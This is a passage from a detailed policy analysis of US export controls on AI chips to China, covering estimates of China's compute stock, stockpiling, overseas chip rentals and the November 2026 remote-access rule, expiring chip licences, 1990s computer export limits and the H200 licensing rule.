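The figure for legal imports comes from company filings and is the most reliable. For Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk used shipment reports and rated speeds, which the chips may not reach in practice. The other two estimates come from simulations that draw uncertain inputs at random many thousands of times. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burnt out.

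A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement provides less support than it appears to, because the second method depends on the share of China's chips running at any moment, which the article puts between 10% and 30%. Each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000, so the full range changes it by 3.7 million, more than the estimate itself.

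Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two estimates. The first starts with the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000, and allows for undetected ones by assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles. The assumed detection rate relies on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch.

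Strictly, only the chips inside China stay behind, since a provider can cut off rented ones, as the next section explains. Without the rentals, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million, close to what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. These chips are also scattered. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that even the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

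For some work, though, measuring in H100-equivalents understates China's computing capacity. ChinaTalk counts almost 1.5 million H20s in the country, but they add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the total because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. The H20 is an estimated 20% better than the H100 at running trained models, so China's H20s alone would match 1.8 million H100s for that purpose.

### What China can add

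The formula for relative position assumed that the target gets no new chips, but China makes its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 output equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is under 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship, but it is large compared with China's existing stock, equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. If 9% of that stock fails and Huawei adds 880,000, China ends 2026 with about 2.5 million, not counting any H200 imports. If the leaders' computing power grows fourfold, China's relative position falls to 35% of what it was, compared with 23% if it could add nothing. If smugglers also kept up the 480,000 a year that Epoch estimates for 2025, the figure would be 42%.

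Epoch based its production estimate on how many chips Huawei's memory supply could support. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half would use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest would use foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

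These figures give some idea of the lasting effect of a temporary relaxation. In January 2026 *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, calculated that the new licensing policy would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice its estimate of China's likely output that year. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so on Epoch's later and higher production figure, the permitted purchases would about equal China's output. If all those chips arrived and Washington then restored the ban, the stock inside China would be about 50% larger than the 1.8 million. With software improving 3- to 10-fold a year, that would let China reach a given capability roughly two to five months sooner. The "paucity of orders" that Bessent described in November suggests that far fewer have arrived.

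### Stockpiling before a ban

Buyers who expect a ban can stockpile before it takes effect. The best-documented case is the American control on memory, which leaked before it took effect in December 2024. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms had by then collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips, and expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. The control will therefore have taken up to two years to have its full effect on Chinese chip production. A sender that restored such a control in a crisis would see little change until long after the crisis had passed.

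Slow rule-making lets buyers acquire hardware that controls are meant to deny them, just as evasion does. BIS took until October 2023 to block the A800 and H800, the slower chips that Nvidia sold to China after the first controls. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 237,000 of them by then. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Those purchases broke the rules from the start, but Huawei already had the dies when Washington found out.

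Buyers probably stockpile more under a reversible control than under a permanent one. A firm that expects to lose its licence has reason to buy next year's chips along with this year's, and to own chips rather than rent them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, observe that owned hardware is "less exposed to policy discontinuities" than rented compute. A target that intends to break its commitments can also stockpile in advance, because it knows about the breach before any inspector does. Limits on the quantity delivered in each period would help by restricting how fast the target could stockpile.

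Beijing has discouraged purchases of H20 and H200 chips, which doesn't fit this account neatly. But a government building up its own chipmakers may prefer scarcity to a stockpile that would take customers from them.

### Trained models and experienced engineers

Unlike a chip, a trained model does not wear out. It is a file that its owner can easily copy, and no inspector could confirm that every copy had been deleted. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models more than a year after BIS blocked the H800, but it trained them largely on chips it had bought while sales were legal. Anyone can now download them. Restoring the control sooner would have left fewer chips for the next model, but it could not have removed a model that was already trained.

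The owner still needs chips to run a model, so a shortage limits how many people or automated agents can use it at once. That limit also loosens over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running models at a given level of performance to about a third each year. Developers can also save compute by training a smaller model on a finished model's answers, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train.

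Engineering skill also stays behind, though some of it is specific to one make of chip. Epoch recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia. Experience with Nvidia's software evidently didn't carry over easily. But Chinese laboratories improve the Ascend's software as they work around such problems, and loosening controls later won't erase what they have learned.

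### Why chipmaking tools are the hardest to take back

A delivered chip adds to the target's stock once and then wears out, while a delivered chipmaking machine adds to the stock every year. Suppose a sender allows one sale of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a separate sale of tools that let a factory make 100,000 a year, then restores both controls. If 9% of chips fail each year, about 62,000 of the imported chips still work after five years, compared with about 418,000 from the factory, which is still running.

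Tools also determine how good the chips can be. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and American and allied controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, although CNAS notes a Reuters report of a prototype. If a sender relaxed this control for even a year, Chinese factories could keep using the machines they bought for as long as those machines ran, and Chinese toolmakers would have working examples to study.

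Rhodium Group calls the controls on chipmaking equipment "foundational", unlike the "transactional" restrictions that Washington used for bargaining in 2025. It also notes that a government can loosen controls on chip sales while keeping those on equipment. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support that combination, since the equipment controls hold back Huawei, its main competitor in China.

The country imposing restrictions keeps some hold over chipmaking tools after delivery, because they need spare parts and regular maintenance. Rhodium reported in 2025 that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron were still servicing equipment that SMIC used to make advanced chips. Withdrawing that service would presumably reduce SMIC's output over time, which is more than Washington can do to an H20 chip already in a Chinese data centre. But the engineers work for Dutch and Japanese companies,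 so Washington would need the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree or would have to extend its own rules to those companies. SMIC could also stock up on parts before the engineers left.

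## Rented computing and chips with expiring licences

A sender can keep some control over computing power after supplying it. It can let the target's companies rent chips in a third country's data centre, where the operator can end their access without moving the chips. It can also sell chips that run only with a current licence, which it can later decline to renew. Chinese companies already rent chips on a large scale, but AI chips with expiring licences are still mostly an idea.

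### Renting before November 2026

A customer who rents chips sends programs and data over the internet and gets back results, which may include a finished model. For years, American export controls did not restrict this business. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A renter could still break American law by hiding behind a shell company, or by renting without a licence while on the Entity List, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经).

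The deals grew quickly. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through an Indonesian data centre. Tencent paid a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. By October 2026 Tencent had agreed to lease 100,000 processors in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026).

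The Institute for Progress forecast that rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, assuming that the trends of the time continued and no new rule was introduced. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports the underlying figures in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. Rented compute would grow from 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, while China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million.

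The current level of rental is also uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. ChinaTalk's median estimate for the end of 2025 was already about 1 million, so either rental barely grew in 2026 or the two groups counted differently.

The US government took more interest in rented computing in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand. In August, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). By 12 November, with the Megaspeed scandal in the news, Chinese firms were hurrying to reserve more capacity (The Business Times, 2026, *Chinese AI firms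 rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal*). This was a kind of stockpiling, but the country imposing restrictions can undo it by barring operators from serving those customers.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for moving the chips and, after that, for changing how a data centre uses them. It does not require one for rental contracts as such.

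Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy Nvidia servers and rent them out. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or through a middleman, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories all have to check who owns their customers.

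"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

or about 330 of the newer B200s. Tencent's Oracle lease would exceed it several hundred times over. The threshold still leaves room for serious work, though. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. On 758 such chips the same job would take about five months.

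An operator can't escape the count by dividing its chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one very large model, because the chips must exchange results constantly, but it would work for running finished models or many small experiments. Tan thinks developers could spread even frontier training across clusters to hide its size.

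The rule also covers changes of use, which lets Washington regulate chips after delivery. If the Malaysian company buys its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to Alibaba above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change, whether or not it took part in the original export.

Existing operators above the threshold "face future export restrictions" if they have no licence when their 90 days end on 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments contestable. In practice, the US government's leverage over a company that already has its chips may depend on whether the company wants more.

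Officials review applications case by case, so they could approve a rental for six months and then refuse the next one. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shops and social media show their users. Alibaba and ByteDance run some of the largest, and an operator that rents chips to them may struggle to tell whether they are using the chips to rank videos or train a chatbot.

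A separate requirement covers advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the seller files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If a government tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from that country, tighten its licensing or blacklist the companies involved.

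The rule targets data centres outside the United States. Tan points out that Chinese firms could also legally rent computing power inside the country, where BIS has few tools because a domestic sale to an American company is not an export. A bill to treat remote access as an export passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and went to the Senate.

### The first weeks

Businesses went further than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they will supply nothing if any capacity goes to Chinese firms. Nvidia had earlier asked only that its overseas cloud partners keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing,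 2026). 정 cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has now told suppliers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that had supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

If sellers avoid every operator with a Chinese customer, case-by-case review works much like a ban. The control also becomes harder to relax, because BIS can't make a nervous supplier ship, even after granting a licence. Access that ended in a few weeks could take much longer to return, because an operator that has since rented its chips to someone else may have none free for years. Tan puts typical contracts in the region at five to seven years.

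정 reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing. National totals suggest a shorter delay. Removing 2.8 million H100-equivalents would cut the national total by 32%, from 8.8 million to 6.0 million. With software improving 3- to 10-fold a year, the remaining chips would do as much work as the original stock within two to four months.

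National totals probably understate how much a cut-off would affect new Chinese models. Data-centre industry sources told 财经 that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home, where weaker chips are sufficient. A cut-off would therefore mainly hinder work on new models and leave existing services running. But according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, yet Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. Chinese laboratories narrow the gap partly through distillation, which they can continue with less hardware.

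### What the customer keeps, and what hosts ignore

A company that trains in Johor and runs its models in Shanghai already has the finished model at home when its access ends. This is a weakness of renting, but a company that buys chips keeps both its models and the chips. The sender could reduce the loss by licensing rentals more freely for running models than for training them, and by capping the operations each customer can use for training. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers do, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so.

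Another approach would be to control the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Diffusion Rule controlled some weights, but BIS removed that control in November along with most of the rest of the rule. Even if BIS brought it back, it would be hard to enforce because customers can copy the files.

Renting can also give Washington information, because American law allows intelligence agencies to collect data on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. These include Oracle but not a Malaysian operator with American chips. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer third countries for this reason, so Washington may have the least information about the customers that interest it most.

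Six months before the rule, Tan set out an argument that Washington should leave rental alone because it could cut off access only once. On this argument, acting early would gain little and push Beijing to speed up its own chipmaking. "Only once" seems too strong, because Washington could cut Chinese companies off again if they returned to rented chips after a thaw. But they would probably return in smaller numbers and keep more work at home, so each cutoff would have less effect than the last.

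Governments that host data centres want the investment, so they have little reason to look closely at who is logging in. In Johor alone, contracted data-centre capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts. Customers can also hide behind shell companies and masked internet addresses. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and, if Congress provides the money, 65 a year later, which is still few for a worldwide business.

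Washington's main response is to threaten to withhold further chips, which should matter to a country that is still building data centres. Tan warns that heavy demands could instead push hosts towards Chinese hardware. Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to export, so that danger is probably some years away.

### How an expiring licence works

Expiring licences would extend this kind of control to chips inside the target country. In a design called *offline licensing*, the manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a public key, a number that lets the chip check digital signatures but not forge them. A licensing body signs a short message that lets that chip run for a set time or number of operations. The owner loads the message like any other file, so the chip never needs an internet connection. A protected circuit checks the signature and tracks how much of the allowance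 is left. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows to a fraction of its speed.

To cut off supply, the sender stops issuing licences, and the hardware enforces the snapback when the current ones expire. The sender doesn't have to find the chips or send them a command. Setting the expiry by a count of operations is safer than using a calendar date, because an owner might feed the chip a false time.

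*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are a more ambitious version. A secure processor beside the AI chip, in a casing that reacts to tampering, enforces rules about how the chip is used. The rules might limit how many chips can work together, or how large a training run they can join. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can load new rules after delivery. A design could require both the sender and the target to sign any rule change. That would reassure the target but stop the sender from tightening the rules alone, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand that the chips' permission to run expires.

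Some of the technology needed for expiring licences already exists. Nvidia's H100 checks that its basic software has a valid signature before it starts, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But a design that withstands tampering by ordinary customers may fail against a state that can take the chip apart in a laboratory. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, thinks manufacturers could add location checks with little delay, using existing chip functions, but that other mechanisms may need years of research. Flexible guarantees are still at the research stage in 2026. The United States does not use expiring licences even for the H200. According to ServerNews, the conditions for H200 sales include compliance procedures at the Chinese buyer and independent testing of the chips in the United States.

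### How much a target can compute after a cut-off

A licence limits how much the target can do after the sender stops renewing it. If there are *N* chips, each performs *s* operations a second, the owner uses a fraction *u* of that speed, and *t* seconds remain, the most it can compute is

*N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

Take 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, with 40% used and 90 days left. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

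100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2022 and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Days left on the licence | Operations possible | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | About one GPT-4 |
| 30 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | A fifth of Grok 4 |
| 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Three-fifths of Grok 4 |
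| 365 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Two and a half times Grok 4 |

If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the biggest in late 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the 90-day total would cover only 6% of that. So a quarterly licence protects a lead at the frontier fairly well. It does much less to stop a developer from training a capable older kind of model, since the 90-day total would be enough to train DeepSeek's V3 more than 90 times.

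The calculation also applies to rented chips when the operator has a notice period. In the 90 days the rule gives existing providers, 100,000 H100s could perform the same 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which are more than twice as fast, could perform around 7 × 10²⁶, more than it took to train Grok 4.

A target that plans to break an agreement will wait until it has just renewed its licences, so the sender should expect the chips to keep working for the full 90 days after a cut-off. Staggering the renewals can halve the average time left. If a ninetieth of the chips come up for renewal each day, the average chip has 45 days left whenever the cut-off comes. The licences would also have to get shorter over the years as software improves. If software improves tenfold in a year, nine days of computing will then achieve what 90 days does now.

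If licences are as short as a week, a clerical delay or computer failure at the licensing office could stop an honest customer's data centre. Buyers would want a reserve of emergency licences, perhaps held by a neutral country, but each day of reserve would allow another day of computing after a cut-off.

### China's complaint about the H20

Buyers are unlikely to welcome chips that can be switched off from abroad. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American specialists that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied the allegation and argued that built-in kill switches would help hackers.

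No public evidence has supported the accusation, and Beijing had its own chipmakers to promote. But if a rumoured switch caused this much trouble, an announced one would probably be unpopular too. The requirement that H200 chips pass through an American laboratory before delivery is unlikely to help.

An announced licence differs from a backdoor because the buyer knows about it, can examine how it works, and can pay less for the chip. An offline licence also sends nothing back to the seller. Chinese companies already accept a much cruder off switch when they rent computing in Malaysia, where the operator can lock them out in minutes. They may well object to expiring licences less than their government does. Beijing has been lukewarm even about H200s with no expiry date, so it would probably want much better chips in return for accepting expiry dates.

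The danger from attackers depends on the design. If chips obey a remote shutdown command, an attacker who can send it could stop every data centre that uses them. Offline licensing has no such command. Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the control but leave the chips running. If an attacker disabled the licensing office, chips would stop only as their licences ran out, which would leave time to restore the office. Engineers can also split the signing key among several secure devices so that stealing one device is not enough to issue licences.

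Tampering by the owner is harder to deal with. A single software trick might unlock all 100,000 chips at once, so Burga wants mechanisms that cost a meaningful amount to defeat on each chip. Even so, he advises against relying on them to sell restricted chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around them. An expiring licence could add some protection to chips that Washington has already decided to sell to China, such as the H200, but it would be a weak argument for selling China better ones.

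### Lighter rules for secure chips

Burga, who works at the Institute for Progress, proposes *conditional export controls* for allied and neutral countries, under which chips would face lighter restrictions if they had features that made them harder to smuggle or misuse. His example is an exception in the Diffusion Rule that let a company in a middle-tier country import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He would cut this limit to 200 for ordinary chips in the countries most likely to divert them. He would keep the old limit for chips that BIS had certified as highly secure, with location checks, expiring licences or similar features.

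He cites a 2016 precedent. BIS exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a set standard, and cloud companies began to advertise that they met that standard. Chipmakers would similarly have a commercial reason to develop better locks, and BIS would not have to design them. If someone broke a lock, BIS could withdraw the certificate to stop further sales under the lighter rule, but the chips already delivered would stay in use with a broken lock.

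The exception ended when BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, so the proposal needs to be attached to a different rule. The November licence requirement for five countries would be an obvious choice, since four of them, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, are on Burga's own list of likely diversion points. BIS could offer faster approval for chips with certified locks going to the five countries. This would let it test expiring licences where a failure would do less harm than in China.

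## Performance limits and volume caps

Governments can loosen a control partway without waiting for chips with expiring licences. They can limit the performance or number of computers a foreign buyer can have, and adjust the limit later. The United States did this with ordinary computers for decades before it did so with AI chips.

### Four kinds of limit

A *performance ceiling* lets sellers export any chip below a stated speed. Officials can check a chip against the ceiling in a laboratory, and sellers know in advance what they can ship. But a ceiling doesn't restrict quantity, so a buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them.

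A *quantity cap* limits total sales, so the sender knows the most it could lose if relations go bad. However, when the Biden administration was preparing country-wide caps, ITIF (2025) objected that a company could hardly know whether its next sale would take a country over the limit. A government office would have to add up every supplier's sales, including those of foreign suppliers.

A *generation lag* permits chips that are at least one generation behind the best. The limit moves each time a company launches a new product, and the company can influence it somewhat by deciding what to call a generation.

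A *home-market share* limits exports to a fraction of domestic sales, for example one chip sold to China for every two sold in the United States. The cap therefore rises and falls with American purchases. Domestic customers like this because it gives them priority.

Fixed performance ceilings and quantity caps change only when an official changes them. Limits set as a lag behind the leading chips or as a share of the market can loosen without any official decision, even if the target country has done nothing to earn it. That makes them awkward for a control that is supposed to follow diplomatic relations.

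### Computers for China in the 1980s

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom, whose main target was the Soviet Union. The United States came to see China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and controlled exports to it less strictly. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into the licensing group that covered most friendly countries. Two years later CoCom let its members approve many less sensitive exports to China without full committee review.

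The Soviet Union did not get the same treatment as China. Computers were equally useful to weapons designers in both countries, so the difference must have been due to diplomacy.

After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States suspended arms sales to China. A February 1990 law required the president to ask CoCom to stop loosening controls on China. The president could end this policy by reporting to Congress that China had made progress on political reform, or that ending it was in the national interest. These measures mostly prevented further loosening and left existing limits unchanged.

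### Limits counted in millions of operations

By the 1990s American export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's specifications. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier had about 50 members, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The administration set one limit for civilian buyers in these countries and a lower one for military buyers, and exporters needed a licence to sell computers above the limit that applied.

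| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

One modern AI chip would exceed the last of these limits thousands of times over.

Congress tried to slow the process in 1997, after the American manufacturer Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. The defence authorisation act passed that November required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce, Defense, State and other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

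The president could raise this notification threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover how widely available the faster machines were, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect American security. In 2000, Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

The timing of the increases suggests that they had little to do with relations with China. The July 1999 increase came less than two months after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and about five weeks after a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear weapons designs. The January 2002 increase came nine months after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Each change also applied to all of the roughly 50 countries in the third tier, and relations with all of them would not have improved at once.

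Technological progress fits the changes in the limits much better. Between October 1995 and January 2002, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months. The usual rule of thumb at the time was that processor performance doubled every 18 months. The military limit rose 95-fold because the administration stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers.

### What the auditors found

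The White House said that machines at the old limits had become too widely available to control. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked this claim repeatedly and was rarely satisfied.

The 1995 decision relied heavily on a study from Stanford University. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that exports of these computers could not be controlled, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. In related testimony, GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers told GAO they had lost no sales there to foreign competitors.

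The July 1999 increase was the first under the new reporting law, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's report did not fully address what Congress had asked for. GAO later said it couldn't assess the justification at all. It pointed out that neither law nor regulation defined the two terms the justification relied on, "widely available" and "uncontrollable".

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that the president raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. The justification was a forecast that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be common. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that only one of ten companies the auditors surveyed had such a machine. Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had not yet released a server with more than 16 processors. The auditors called the decision "analytically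 weak" and premature. In 2006 the government switched to a new unit, the weighted teraflop, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president's justification did not fully meet the law's requirements.

The spread of ordinary technology drove the changes to the limits, but the changes often relied on forecasts of that spread, and much of the information came from companies that wanted to sell the machines. Computers did keep getting faster, so the forecasts usually came true, but later than predicted. That delay matters for a security control because the buyer gets the machine during the years when it is still scarce.

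GAO also found a more basic problem when it reviewed the August 2000 increase. A limit on single machines was ineffective because a buyer could link many slower, uncontrolled computers to get the same performance. AI developers now routinely link computers this way.

### What the H200 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule combines several of these limits. Officials will consider an application case by case only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000, so the drafters seem to have set the limits just above it. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well over the TPP limit.

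The memory limit addresses a weakness that the H20 had exposed by combining slow arithmetic with fast memory. A chip has to meet both this limit and the one on arithmetic performance. McGuire describes them as alternatives in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, but a rule that required a chip to meet only one would be much looser.

The rule also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau can be no more than 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. Because the cap applies to one manufacturer's product, the seller can calculate the limit from its own records, which avoids ITIF's objection to caps for whole countries.

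The exporter must then certify several other things:

- The sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips, or take factory capacity from American buyers.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will have remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
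- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the chips' specifications, if necessary by testing a sample from each batch.

The laboratory checks that a chip is no more powerful than the application states, but it can't determine who will use the chip. Sending the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25% import tariff, which, as CNAS explains, works as an export fee without formally being one.

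An exporter that fails a condition can still apply, but officials then start from a presumption of denial. CNAS therefore calls the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint".

The supply condition gives officials a lot of discretion. The H200 uses the same TSMC production process as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output for 2026. McGuire notes that a promise that exports will not take any capacity from American buyers would, if read literally, block almost every sale. A loose reading would block none. BIS could therefore tighten or relax the control without changing the rule's text. This flexibility is useful for diplomacy, but buyers in China can't tell from the text how many chips they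 will be able to buy.

### How much computing power the rule could release

The CNAS estimate of almost 900,000 H200-equivalents starts from Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, from which CNAS infers that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s worldwide. It assumes that American customers bought 85% of them, because the United States had roughly that share of the world's AI compute outside China in early 2025. Half of the American total is the cap:

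2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

The same calculation for AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 41,000 more. The H100 and several other AMD chips also meet the performance limits, but CNAS left them out because it expected the administration to license only chips subject to the tariff, which covers only the H200 and MI325X. Including them all raises its estimate to 2.3 million.

McGuire also starts from two million H200s but treats them all as American sales, which gives a cap of one million. He estimates that a million H200s would raise the compute China installs in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. That implies Chinese production equal to about 400,000 H200s. CNAS reached a similar figure, 390,000, by averaging two forecasts of Huawei's output.

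Later evidence suggests this assumption is too low. If Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, as Epoch AI now expects, a million H200s would add about 114% to it, less than half of McGuire's figure. That percentage is relative to one year's additions, so the percentage increase in China's total stock would be smaller.

### Licences and deliveries up to December 2026

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control law to publish some American licensing data, which are normally confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period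 as December 2025 to May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

The total is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, but it doesn't show that the H200 licences had reached the limit, because it covers both Nvidia and AMD chips and may include models that CNAS did not count.

Far fewer chips arrived. In July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August.

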